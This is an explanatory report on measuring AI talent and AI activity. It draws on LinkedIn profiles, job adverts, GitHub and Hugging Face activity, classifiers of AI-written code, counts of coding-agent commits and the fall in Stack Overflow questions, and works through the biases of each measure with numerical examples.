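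**Net AI talent migration** is the number of people classed as AI talent who move to a country minus the number who leave, per 10,000 LinkedIn members. LinkedIn counts a move when a member changes the location on their profile. If a country has 2 million members, and 1,500 AI talent arrive and 900 leave, the net rate is 600 ÷ 2,000,000 × 10,000 = 3.

The first three measures rank countries very differently. These are Stanford HAI's latest figures:

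| | AI talent concentration, 2025 | Relative skill penetration, 2015–25 | Relative AI hiring growth, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2.10% | 1.38 | 6.4% |
| Singapore | 1.82% | 1.43 | 7.8% |
| Germany | 1.15% | 1.83 | 7.8% |
| Canada | 1.01% | 1.54 | 10.2% |
| India | 1.01% | 2.95 | 4.4% |
| United States | 0.88% | 2.02 | 9.0% |

India leads the world in skill penetration but has the same concentration as Canada, possibly because Indian engineers list AI skills far more often than engineers elsewhere but make up a modest share of the country's members. Penetration also covers skills that members have added since 2015, so it is a poor measure of what changed last year.

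India's hiring figure looks low beside a widely reported one. According to LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India* (2026), LinkedIn reported in its update for April 2026 that AI engineering hiring in the country grew 59.5% in a year, the fastest growth in the world. That figure is not relative to other hiring. If employers are hiring more people of every kind, AI hiring can grow quickly and still barely outpace the rest. The two figures also cover different periods, so neither can be converted into the other.

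Luxembourg had the highest net migration of AI talent in 2025, at 5.23 per 10,000 LinkedIn members, compared with 1.22 in the United States. These numbers are small because the measure divides by all members, not just AI talent. AI talent make up about 160 of every 10,000 members in Luxembourg and 88 in the United States, so migration added roughly 3% to Luxembourg's AI talent and just over 1% to America's. Stanford HAI's AI Index also includes a different count, in which the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That fall is consistent with positive net migration, because arrivals can drop steeply and still exceed departures, and because researchers and developers are a narrower group than LinkedIn's AI talent.

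Changes in method also make comparisons over time difficult. LinkedIn's migration figures from 2019 onwards include people with AI job titles as well as those with AI skills, and since 2023 only engineering skills have counted. The 2025 AI Index used a 12-month average for the hiring measure, while the 2026 edition used a three-month average, which is more sensitive to short-term swings.

### Missing members and old profiles

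LinkedIn's membership varies widely between countries, which can affect measured AI concentration (the share of members who work in AI) more than real differences in AI work do. Suppose two countries each have 10 million workers, of whom 100,000 (1%) work in AI, and 90% of the AI workers in each country are on LinkedIn. If the first country has 8 million LinkedIn members and the second has 3 million, AI concentration is 1.1% in the first and 3% in the second.

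The country with fewer members looks more AI-intensive because its office workers joined LinkedIn and most of its other workers did not. OECD.AI's 40% membership rule limits this error, but India is exempt, so India's figure of 1.01% probably overstates AI talent's share of its workforce. The rule does not correct for differences in membership between occupations within a country.

Profiles also go out of date. LinkedIn's AI talent includes anyone who has ever held an AI job, so a data scientist who left in 2019 to run a restaurant still counts unless she deletes the old job from her profile. The concentration of AI talent has grown since 2019, more than doubling in the United Arab Emirates, India and Saudi Arabia, but some of this growth could come from continuing to count people who have left AI work.

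Finally, members declare their own skills. Some exaggerate, while experienced engineers with secure jobs may list very little. These habits change when a skill becomes fashionable, so they affect the growth of the count as well as its level. People who have used machine learning for years then have a reason to list it for the first time, as do people who have taken a short course.

### How an added skill becomes a reported job

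CBRE, a commercial property company, counts technology workers each year because they affect demand for offices. Its *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) put the number of these workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada at 751,000 in mid-2026, up 45% from 517,000 in 2025. The count comes from LinkedIn Talent Insights, a tool that summarises members' profiles.

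If a data engineer at a New York bank adds "machine learning" to her profile, a count of tech workers with AI skills rises by one, even though her job and salary haven't changed. LinkedIn's hiring rate would not count her, because she has not added a new employer. A reader who treats growth in the number of AI-skilled workers as a measure of hiring would mistake her for a new hire.

According to CBRE's report, the San Francisco Bay Area and New York each added more than 20,000 AI specialists in a year. CBRE's press release, *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), describes the Bay Area's increase as "more than 20,000 artificial intelligence jobs". The Bay Area had 76,079 AI-skilled workers in the 2025 count and nearly 99,000 in the 2026 count, so the added "jobs" appear to be the difference between two counts of profiles.

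Press coverage then mixed this count with official statistics. The headline of *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years, surpassing San Francisco* (Estrada, 2026) links New York's gain to surging AI hiring. The 30,640 figure is sound, but CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026) takes it from government employment data on all tech workers between 2022 and 2025. Those data do not show how many of the new workers have anything to do with AI.

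The State of AI (2026), a website that examined the count, argues that hiring cannot explain all of the growth. It puts the increase in AI-skilled workers over two years at about 426,000, more than twice the 173,000 tech jobs that the United States added in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is weakened by leaving out Canada, which added 91,300 tech jobs in 2025 alone, and by setting a gross change against a net one. A firm that dismisses 100 web developers and hires 100 machine learning engineers has made 100 AI hires without adding a job, and CBRE reports that American technology firms have been replacing other roles with AI ones.

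Better evidence of relabelling comes from CBRE's 2025 release, which says that organisations had begun to strengthen the AI expertise of existing staff as well as hire specialists. It is unknown how the 234,000 divides between the two. Someone with individual profile histories could find out by checking which of the people who entered the count during the year had changed employer. If 300 of every 1,000 had done so and another 100 were graduates in their first job, at most 400 would be new hires. The other 600 would have learned a skill, listed an old one or exaggerated.

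Job adverts offer some evidence that AI hiring has increased, but less than AI's share of tech listings suggests. According to CBRE's analysis of Lightcast data, AI roles made up 31% of American tech listings in June 2026, up from 11% in mid-2022. The number of AI listings grew by only a third over that period, and most of the rise in the share came from a 60% fall in other tech listings.

The 751,000 figure can still be useful as a measure of the supply of AI skills. If the data engineer really has learned to build machine learning models, that supply has increased, and the count should include her.

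### Vacancies and profiles in Europe

interface and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, compared the skills employers ask for with those workers have. On both sides they used the same three tiers: tier 0 for AI users, such as a business analyst with ready-made reporting tools; tier 1 for software and data professionals, such as a data scientist who builds simple predictive models; and tier 2 for advanced engineers and researchers, such as those who design neural networks.

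To measure demand, the researchers used 71.6 million Lightcast job adverts from 30 European countries between May 2023 and April 2024. They assigned each of 251 AI skills to a tier by hand, then gave each advert the tier of its most advanced AI skill. About 620,000 adverts, or 0.9%, listed at least one AI skill. Almost two-thirds of these were for jobs outside information technology occupations, although AI skills appeared in 4.3% of adverts for information technology occupations and 0.6% of the rest.

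To estimate supply, they identified about 1.6 million people as the technical AI workforce from Revelio's 659 million profiles worldwide. They randomly sampled 1,000 of these people in each country, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, assigned each person to a tier based on their jobs, education and skills. They then multiplied each tier's share of the sample by the size of the country's AI workforce to estimate the number of people in that tier.

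Nineteen countries had data on both sides. On average, the tiers divided like this:

| | AI vacancies | AI talent |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 29% | 22% |
| Tier 1 | 47% | 63% |
| Tier 2 | 24% | 15% |

Vacancies in the lowest and highest tiers outnumbered the workers whose profiles matched them. In many countries there was about one person for every tier 1 vacancy, but fewer than one for every two vacancies in tiers 0 and 2. Finland had about seven people per tier 1 vacancy. More than a third of AI vacancies in the Netherlands and Austria required tier 2 skills, while more than half of those in Finland, Czechia and Slovakia required nothing above tier 0.

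The apparent shortage of AI-literate workers is the least convincing result. The sample contained only people already identified as part of the AI workforce, so it would probably have missed an office worker who uses ChatGPT every day. The job adverts were not filtered this way, so a marketing job that asked for prompt engineering counted.

The tier 2 gap is more plausible, but adverts and people were classified by different rules. A single mention of deep learning put an advert in tier 2, even if the job was mostly routine data analysis, whereas the model classified people based on their whole profile. That difference alone would make demand for advanced skills look higher than supply.

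The language model's errors may have had the opposite effect. Its labels matched human labels on 80 of 100 test profiles. Suppose 1,000 profiles truly divided into 200 in tier 0, 700 in tier 1 and 100 in tier 2, and the model classified 80% of each tier correctly. If it split its tier 1 mistakes evenly between the other tiers and put all its other mistakes in tier 1, it would count 230, 620 and 150. These counts are very close to the published averages, although the true share of tier 2 would be only 10%. interface does not report which tiers the model confused, so the real error could be quite different.

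The number of people per vacancy is even harder to interpret, because it divides a stock of people by a year's flow of adverts. A city with 1,000 engineers and 250 replacement adverts a year has four people per vacancy even when supply meets demand. A ratio of one would mean that employers advertised a job for every existing worker in a year. Fast growth could explain some of such a low ratio, but reposted adverts and counting adverts that mention just one AI skill probably explain more. Finland's ratio of seven may reflect how few Finnish adverts mention AI skills rather than a surplus of engineers. Green and Lamby also found that few Finnish adverts mention them.

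interface itself warns that the ratio does not measure shortages, since many people are not looking for work. Its conclusion nevertheless refers to a "shortage of deep AI expertise". The comparison supports a weaker claim, that adverts mention advanced skills more often than the profiles of AI workers show them.

### Weights and outside checks

According to interface, Revelio tries to correct for missing people by giving more weight to roles and locations that its profiles under-represent. Suppose 80,000 of a country's 100,000 developers have profiles, but 50,000 of its 500,000 shop workers do. Each developer's profile would count as 1.25 people and each shop worker's as 10. The weighted profiles match the real mix of occupations, but an error in a shop worker's profile counts eight times as much as one in a developer's. The weighting also doesn't correct for any difference in skills between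 developers who have profiles and those who don't.

Revelio also predicts skills that people have not listed. This helps with engineers who write only a job title, but a predicted skill is a guess about what such people usually know. Revelio's list of skills also has gaps, including some in AI chip design. LinkedIn's published measures simply divide by membership, so the reader has to allow for differences in who joins.

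Some breakdowns are less certain than the totals. interface found that women made up 39% of Finland's tier 2 talent, the highest share in its study. Revelio estimated each person's gender from their first name, and its estimates for uncommon names are essentially random. If 150 of the 1,000 Finnish profiles were in tier 2, sampling error alone would be about eight percentage points either way.

Outsiders can check LinkedIn's definitions and list of AI skills, and they can compare its membership in a country with official labour force figures. But they cannot see the profiles behind a published percentage, so they cannot estimate the precision of the two-skill rule. With individual profiles from a company such as Revelio, researchers can label a sample by hand, compare the number of people in each occupation with a labour force survey, and recount earlier years under one definition. interface's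 test of 100 profiles is a useful start, but its margin of error is about eight points. A larger test would still show only whether the model classified the profiles correctly. To find out whether those people build AI systems, researchers would have to ask them or their employers.

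## Measuring AI development from public code and model repositories

Public code shows work that someone has done, whereas a LinkedIn profile lists the skills a person claims to have. Public code is also easier to check, because anyone can open a project on GitHub, read the code and see who changed it and when.

Measures of public coding activity include counts of repositories (project folders), commits (saved changes), forks and stars. A fork is a developer's copy of someone else's repository, usually made to modify it. A star is a bookmark that a user adds with one click. Commits record work on a project, while forks and stars record other people's interest in it.

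### How researchers identify AI projects

The simplest method uses topic labels, which owners attach to a repository so that others can find it. OECD.AI relies on 439 labels that Gonzalez and colleagues identified in 2020, plus "machine learning", "deep learning" and "artificial intelligence". GitHub suggests labels based on a project's content, but *GitHub data* explains that they appear only if the owner confirms them. If a hospital team publishes a model for reading X-rays and never adds a label, a search for these labels will miss it. A page of links to machine learning courses could count as an AI project even though it contains no code. The 2020 list also predates ChatGPT, so the search would miss a project labelled only "chatgpt" unless someone has extended the list.

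Searching repository descriptions for keywords can find some of the projects without labels. Baruffaldi and colleagues used this approach in the OECD's 2020 study of AI in science and technology. But descriptions are often too short to help. A hospital team, for example, might write only "code for our 2025 paper".

To find generative AI projects on GitHub, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, first selected every repository whose labels or description contained a term from a starting list. They then collected about 14,000 labels from these repositories, decided which ones concerned generative AI, and searched GitHub again using those. Their published list has 683 topics. Like the relatedness score that Babina and colleagues calculated for job adverts, this procedure finds terms that nobody thought of at the start, but it requires thousands of separate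 judgements instead of one threshold.

A researcher can also search the code itself. Most programs import libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and a project that imports PyTorch or TensorFlow probably involves machine learning. This method would find the hospital team's model, but it would also find every student's copy of the same exercise and miss a speech recognition program that a developer wrote from scratch. Projects that import a library for sending questions to ChatGPT are harder to classify, because their developers build products on another company's model.

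Researchers can test any of these searches on a hand-labelled sample, as they do with job adverts. The best place to look for missed projects is among unlabelled projects that import AI libraries.

### Projects, commits, contributors or stars

The choice of unit can matter more than the search method. Suppose an AI laboratory maintains one large project, and 80 students on a university course each publish a small one:

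| | Laboratory | Students | Laboratory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1 | 80 | 1% |
| Contributors | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Commits | 5,000 | 800 | 86% |
| Stars | 20,000 | 60 | 99.7% |

A laboratory can account for almost none of the activity or almost all of it, depending on what is counted. Counting projects gives a homework exercise the same weight as a major library, and counting contributors gives someone who corrects one spelling mistake the same weight as the main author. The number of commits depends on habit, since one developer may save a change every ten minutes and another once a day. Some teams also "squash" all the commits for a new feature into one before adding it to the project. Stars measure attention, and a popular tutorial can collect more of them than a difficult piece of engineering.

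OECD.AI uses commits to divide each project among countries, but gives every project a total weight of one, so a laboratory's project would count no more than a single student's. Filtering projects by "impact" (the number of forks) or "popularity" (the number of stars) can reduce this problem. Both filters apply to whole projects, so they can exclude months of work on an obscure project while keeping a trivial correction to a popular one.

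The filters can also make recent years look less productive than they were. OECD.AI dates a project by when its owner created it, and older projects have had more time to collect stars. If good projects gain 20 stars a year, one from 2021 will have about 100 by 2026 and one from 2025 about 20. A threshold of 50 stars would keep the older project and drop the newer one.

Country rankings also depend on what is counted. India overtook the United States in the number of open-source contributors in 2025, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025). This count does not measure how much each person contributed, so it does not show whether Indian developers wrote more public code.

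### GitHub's own figures

According to It's FOSS, GitHub had more than 180 million developers and 630 million repositories in 2025. The 5.6 million AI projects in Stanford HAI's count would be just under 1% of those repositories, though the two totals may include different kinds of repository. Neither total measures how many people build AI, because a developer can own many projects and a project can have hundreds of contributors.

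Dohmke and his co-authors found that the numbers of repositories, forks, commits and contributors for generative AI projects were all rising steeply in 2023, with the United States in the lead. They concluded that individuals were doing the most building with AI on GitHub. Of the 20 accounts with the most stars on generative AI projects, nine belonged to individuals and two to large technology companies. By forks, individuals had ten of the top 20 and large companies had two. Twenty accounts are thin evidence for this conclusion, especially since stars and forks measure attention rather than work. An engineer at a large company can also publish from a personal account.

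Any count of GitHub activity needs its unit checked, because a push sends changes from a developer's computer to GitHub and can contain several commits. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" and "commits" for the same total. For the 12 months to September 2026, GitHub counted 17.9 billion pushes and 34.3 billion commits, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

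GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026. EconoTimes describes this as more than five times the number a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* describes it as a sixfold increase. Those multiples imply between 1.2 and 1.5 billion commits in September 2025 alone, so the figure of 986 million for a whole year must have measured something narrower. Comparing that figure with 34.3 billion commits would suggest 35-fold growth in about a year, much more than GitHub's engineers reported.

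### Models and datasets on Hugging Face

Code is only part of an AI system. Developers also share trained models and training data, most prominently on the website Hugging Face. OECD.AI collects each model's author, task and upload time, and each dataset's number of downloads. Uploads, like commits, are a sign of development, while downloads are closer to use. Downloads are probably a better sign of use than stars, because people usually download a file to use it. However, a program that fetches the same file every night would add 365 downloads a year without any new user.

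The main problem with counting uploads is that many models are modified versions of others. If a company releases a model and 100 people fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular purpose) and upload the results, the site has 101 models. The OECD's note *Hugging Face* warns that its figures may include such double counting, because the OECD cannot tell which models derive from others.

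OECD.AI also estimates what each model would have cost to train, which could in principle give large models more weight than small ones. The estimate starts from the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model:

computing operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

OECD.AI assumes that a model is trained on 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore be trained on 140 billion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. The note assumes a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, works at 55% efficiency and costs $1.10 an hour. Training the model would then take about 9,500 chip-hours and cost roughly $10,500.

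This assumes that developers trained every model from scratch. All 101 models in the example would get the same estimate, for a total of more than $1 million, although only the first needed the full training. Most models also lack a parameter count; only about 13% of those with an upload time have one.

### Private code, other platforms and bought stars

Public code is a small part of all code. According to *GitHub Statistics*, a summary of GitHub's data by the software company Panto, 81.5% of contributions in 2025 were to private repositories. Even with access to every public project, a researcher would see less than a fifth of the activity on GitHub and none of the code that companies keep on their own servers.

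Coverage is probably even lower for some kinds of AI work, since the companies with the most advanced models rarely publish the code behind them. A university group that publishes everything will look more active than a bank that has ten times as many AI developers but keeps its code private. A firm can also make a private project public after several years, which may add its whole commit history to the public record at once. Researchers who collect data at different times can then get different counts for the same past year.

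Many developers in China share code on Gitee, a rival to GitHub, so a count based on GitHub alone will understate Chinese activity.

Star counts can be inflated because sellers offer stars in bulk from fake or hired accounts. A project with ten real stars needs only 90 purchased ones to pass a 100-star popularity filter. Researchers can look for sudden jumps in stars or for accounts whose only activity is starring projects. They can also rank projects by the number of outside contributors, which is harder to fake.

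### Building AI and coding with AI

Public code now contains traces of both building AI and using AI to write code. A developer who writes a hotel booking site with GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, is doing only the second, while a researcher who writes a new training method by hand is doing only the first. Dohmke and colleagues reported on both activities in the same paper. They used 683 topics to identify people building generative AI, and they found that 934,533 Copilot users accepted about 30% of its suggestions.

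Searches for AI projects can mistakenly include ordinary software written with AI tools. Developers who use coding agents, programs that write and change code with little supervision, often add a file of instructions for the agent to the repository. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 872,448 files named CLAUDE.md and 1,105,920 named AGENTS.md on GitHub in October 2026. A search of all project text for "Claude" or "AI agent" would flag a booking site that contained such a file, much as Ontario's disclosures about AI use in hiring make an advert for a cashier look like an AI posting. Excluding these files before the search would avoid many of the false matches.

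### Detecting AI-written code

Much AI-written code is not labelled as such. In *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise it from the code itself. They collected 31 million commits made to Python projects from 2019 to 2024. The commits came from 100,097 American developers and 60,000 developers in China, France, Germany, India and Russia, sampled at 2,000 per country per year.

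The classifier assesses one function (a block of code that performs a single task) at a time. To train it, the team needed functions known to be written by humans or by AI. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before capable generative AI existed. One language model described each human-written function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from that description. Both versions did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in how people and AI models write code rather than differences in what the code was for.

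In tests on functions it had not seen, the classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.96. This means that, given one AI-written and one human-written function at random, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time, which is different from classifying 96% of functions correctly. The classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from people's real conversations with AI.

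Even a good classifier flags some human code and misses some AI code. Daniotti and colleagues' 2025 draft gives the correction they used:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The true positive rate (recall) is the share of AI-written functions that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written functions that it flags. If these rates are 90% and 8%, and the classifier flags 32% of all functions, the estimated share of AI-written functions is (0.32 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08), or about 29%.

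The correction works only if error rates on real code match those in the test. If the false positive rate had risen to 12% because programmers had started to imitate the style of AI code, the true share in this example would be about 26%. The human examples included some from 2022 and 2024 to allow for changes in style, but most were older.

### How much code AI wrote, and what it did to output

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' Python functions, compared with 23% to 24% in France and Germany and 20% in India. Russia and China were well behind, at 15.4% and 11.7% in the 2025 draft, which used a larger set of commits and had slightly higher figures for most countries. American providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic block access in both countries. Chinese developers' use of Gitee makes the figure for China less certain.

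Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers. The researchers found no difference in AI use between men and women, though they had to infer gender from first names.

They then tested whether developers produced more when they used more AI. Their model compares each developer with the same person at other times:

log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

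The developer effect removes lasting differences between developers, such as some always committing more than others. The quarter effect removes changes that affect everyone at once. The coefficient β then shows how output changes as a developer's AI share rises.

Daniotti and colleagues found that going from no AI use to the American average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. The whole gain was among experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. There was no statistically significant effect among early-career developers, who used AI most. Developers also tried 2.7% more new combinations of libraries, which suggests that AI helped them move into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

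These results do not prove that AI caused the increase. A developer might start a new project, write more code than usual and try an AI assistant for the first time, all in the same quarter. The draft includes a placebo test on data from before 2022, when any AI use the classifier detected was almost certainly a false positive. Detected AI use did not significantly predict output in those years, which makes it less likely that the classifier was flagging the style of productive developers. The test can't rule out that new projects explain both the extra code and the AI use.

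Measurement error probably pushes down the estimated effect of AI use on commits. In the draft, the team judged a developer's AI use from eight functions at a time, so misclassifying one function changed the measured share by 12.5 percentage points. Random errors tend to make a real relationship look weaker, and the estimated effect grew when the team used more functions. Experiments have found larger gains, equivalent to 6.0% to 15.7% at the same level of AI use, but most measured how fast people finished tasks rather than how many commits they made.

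The study covers only open-source Python, and its data end in 2024, when developers mostly used AI to suggest code that they reviewed and committed themselves. Coding agents have since begun to make commits directly.

### Counting the agents' commits

Agents leave traces in different places, so any single search misses most of them. In the broadest count so far, Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

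- accounts that belong to an agent
- standard phrases in the message attached to a commit, such as a line naming Claude as co-author
- a tool's name after the developer's own name
- instruction files such as CLAUDE.md.

A search for the account of Anthropic's Claude Code found 28,154 commits by late 2025. Also searching for the phrases that the agent adds to commit messages raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. This total is a minimum because developers can remove the phrases or turn them off. Instruction files show that someone set up a project for an agent, but not that the agent did anything. Only 63.6% of the projects with Claude files also had commits that the researchers could attribute to Claude.

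Agents can also submit work through pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a project. When Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with AIDev, a separate dataset of pull requests, the results were almost opposite:

| Agent | Pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Commits, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

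Codex mostly works through pull requests, and its name can disappear from a project's history when a team squashes the commits in one. Claude Code usually commits directly. The different periods covered cannot explain such large gaps between pull request and commit counts. The choice of record also affects what agents seem to do. New features made up 45% of Devin's classifiable pull requests but 21% of its commits, where fixes were more common.

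Estimates of how much AI contributes to code therefore depend on the unit, just as estimates of AI development do:

| What the share measures | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written Python functions, United States | End of 2024 | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues |
| Projects with traces of agents | October 2025 | 15–19% | *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* |
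| Projects with traces of agents | February 2026 | 22–29% | *Who Finishes the Job?* |
| Commits by agents, in projects that use them | March 2026 | 6.7% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Pull requests that an agent started | September 2026 | Over 40% | EconoTimes |

The two project shares show rapid adoption. The first comes from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and the second from *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which takes it from work by Robbes and colleagues on more than 120,000 repositories. A project with a single agent commit can count as much as one in which agents write nearly everything, so these shares are a poor measure of volume. The 6.7% figure, up from 1.6% in December 2025, does measure volume. It excludes ordinary bots, such as programs that update software automatically, and projects with no detected agent commits. Including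 those projects would lower the share, and counting agents that leave no trace would raise it.

GitHub's figures have better coverage because it can see private repositories and its own agents' activity. The share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September. The number of these pull requests grew about sixfold over the same period, to 110 million. These figures imply that other pull requests also increased, from around 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of the others may have come from agents that GitHub did not recognise, or from people who used AI and submitted the result themselves.

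Coding agents have made commits a poor measure of human effort. Suppose 1,000 developers in a country each make ten commits a week, and then 200 of them start using agents and make 80 a week instead. The weekly total rises from 10,000 to 24,000, although the number of developers hasn't changed and they may not be working longer hours. An eightfold increase is plausible, since EconoTimes reports that new repositories with an agent instruction file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one, though busier projects may also be more likely to adopt agents.

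Giving each project a total weight of one, as OECD.AI does, stops a large number of commits to one project from raising the overall count. It does not help if agents also make it easier to start new projects, or if contributors to a shared project use agents more in one country than in another. Removing every commit with an agent's name would also remove the work of the people who direct the agents. Counting people who contribute at least once a month gives a better estimate of how many developers are active, provided the researcher excludes the agents' own accounts.

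## Measuring AI activity from questions on programming forums

Coding agents have inflated commit counts, but chatbots have reduced the number of questions on programming forums. Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 1,000 in October 2026. Many developers now ask a chatbot instead, so the number of public questions about AI can fall because more people are using AI.

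People who solve a problem alone, ask a colleague or find an earlier answer don't post a question on the forum. As a tool ages, the forum accumulates answers to common problems, so the number of new questions can fall even while the number of users grows.

### Selecting AI questions by tag

OECD.AI identifies AI questions by the tags users attach to them, such as "pytorch" or "computer-vision". This is simpler than searching job adverts, because the person asking has already chosen a standard label. Most of the tags on OECD.AI's list name machine learning methods and tools, so the count leans towards people who build AI.

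The list of tags, published in the OECD's *Stack Overflow Methodological note*, still includes some that are too broad and omits others that are needed. The "automation" tag could bring in questions unrelated to AI, such as one about a script that fills in spreadsheets. No tag refers to large language models or ChatGPT, so a question about connecting a booking site to a chatbot would count only if the developer also added an older tag, such as "nlp" (natural language processing).

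A researcher can test the list on a hand-labelled sample, as with job adverts. The forum's decline has made this much easier. At a minute per question, one person could read every question from October 2026 in about 14 hours and measure the list's recall directly.

OECD.AI also grades the quality of questions and answers by their score, which is positive votes minus negative votes. A score of zero or less is low quality, between zero and five is medium, and above five is high. The note does not specify a grade for a score of exactly five. Recent posts can look worse than they are because they have had less time to collect votes, just as new GitHub projects have fewer stars.

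### Who asks and who answers

Forum data can show which countries supply expertise to others, which adverts and profiles cannot. OECD.AI records a knowledge flow when a user in one country answers a question from a user in another. The flow is incoming for the country that asked and outgoing for the country that answered. Suppose users in three countries ask 400 AI questions, and each gets one answer:

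| | Answered from Brazil | Answered from Germany | Answered from India | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in Brazil | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Asked in Germany | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Asked in India | 10 | 40 | 150 | 200 |

Brazil has an incoming flow of 90 and an outgoing flow of 20. India has an incoming flow of 50 and an outgoing flow of 100, so it gives the other two countries twice as many answers as it receives from them. The 150 questions that Indians answered for each other do not count as flows, although those answers may be just as useful.

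Because answers can be wrong, counting only accepted answers gives a better measure of useful expertise, but it leaves out good answers to people who never came back to accept one. A pair of asker and answerer is also usable only if both have a known location. As of June 2022, OECD.AI could identify the country of only about a quarter of posts. If that rate applied to both askers and answerers, independently of each other, about 6% of the pairs would be usable.

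### What a rise in questions can mean

Questions can be an early sign of which tools people are learning. A developer can post about a new library on the day it comes out, while employers may take months to mention it in adverts. But the number of questions depends on three things:

questions = users × problems per user × share of problems asked on the forum

Suppose a library has 10,000 users who each have two problems a month and post 5% of them on a forum. The forum receives 1,000 questions a month. That number would double if the library gained another 10,000 such users, or if poor documentation or a new version that broke old code gave each user four problems a month instead of two. An influx of beginners would also increase it, because they have more problems than experienced users.

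Comparing the number of questions about a library with its downloads can help explain a rise in questions. If questions double while downloads stay flat, a bad release is more likely than a surge in popularity. Reading a sample of the questions would show whether most came from beginners.

The last term in the formula has changed most since ChatGPT's release. If the library's users tripled to 30,000 but posted only 0.5% of their problems, because a chatbot solved the rest, the forum would receive 300 questions, 70% fewer than before.

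### How ChatGPT affected posting

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) provides the best-known estimate of this effect. Weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Posting was already declining, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT.

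They compared Stack Overflow with four forums whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were for mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country. Their data ran from January 2022 to May 2023, with 48 weeks before the release and 25 after it. The model was:

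log(posts) = forum effect + week effect + β × treated + error

"Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise. As in Daniotti and colleagues' model of commits, the two effects remove lasting differences between forums and changes shared by all of them, so β measures how far posting on Stack Overflow fell relative to the other forums. For example, if posts fell by a third on Stack Overflow and by 11% on the other forums, the relative fall would be 25%.

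Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated β at −0.163, or an average fall in posting of 15% over the six months. The effect grew as more people adopted ChatGPT and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. They consider this a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, which would have reduced posting on the comparison forums too.

Questions alone fell by an estimated 10%, but this estimate is less certain, with a margin of error from roughly no change to a fall of 20%. The 25% figure is therefore unsuitable for correcting counts of questions used to measure AI activity.

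The method assumes that without ChatGPT, all five forums would have followed similar trends. They did so before ChatGPT's release, which makes the assumption more plausible. Three of the comparison forums also belong to the same network as Stack Overflow, so a change in the network's rules would probably have affected them too.

The researchers found that the quality of posts changed little as their number fell. They measured quality by the votes each post had received five weeks after it appeared, so that old and new posts had the same time to collect votes. Posts by people with some experience of the site fell by over a fifth, compared with 8% for first-time posters. Burtch and colleagues, using a different method, instead found a sharp drop among new users, so it remains unclear which group cut back more.

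According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release. Seven months later, novel questions made up 40.9% of posts, their highest share between 2020 and 2023. Many of these questions combined niche areas of expertise in new ways. A typical question from late 2023 may therefore be about a rarer problem than one from 2021, even if both have the same tag.

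A researcher who adds other forums to Stack Overflow data cannot assume that ChatGPT affected them in the same way. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot can answer directly with control communities. Posting was about 5% higher than expected in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the margin of error ruled out the 8.3% fall that an earlier study had reported for advice communities on the site. Reddit covers far more than programming, so this result does not necessarily contradict the findings from Stack Overflow.

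### Why Stack Overflow declined

The fall since then has been much larger than anything in the 2024 study. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

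In October 2026, users had asked only 808 questions by the 29th, according to CNews' *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026).

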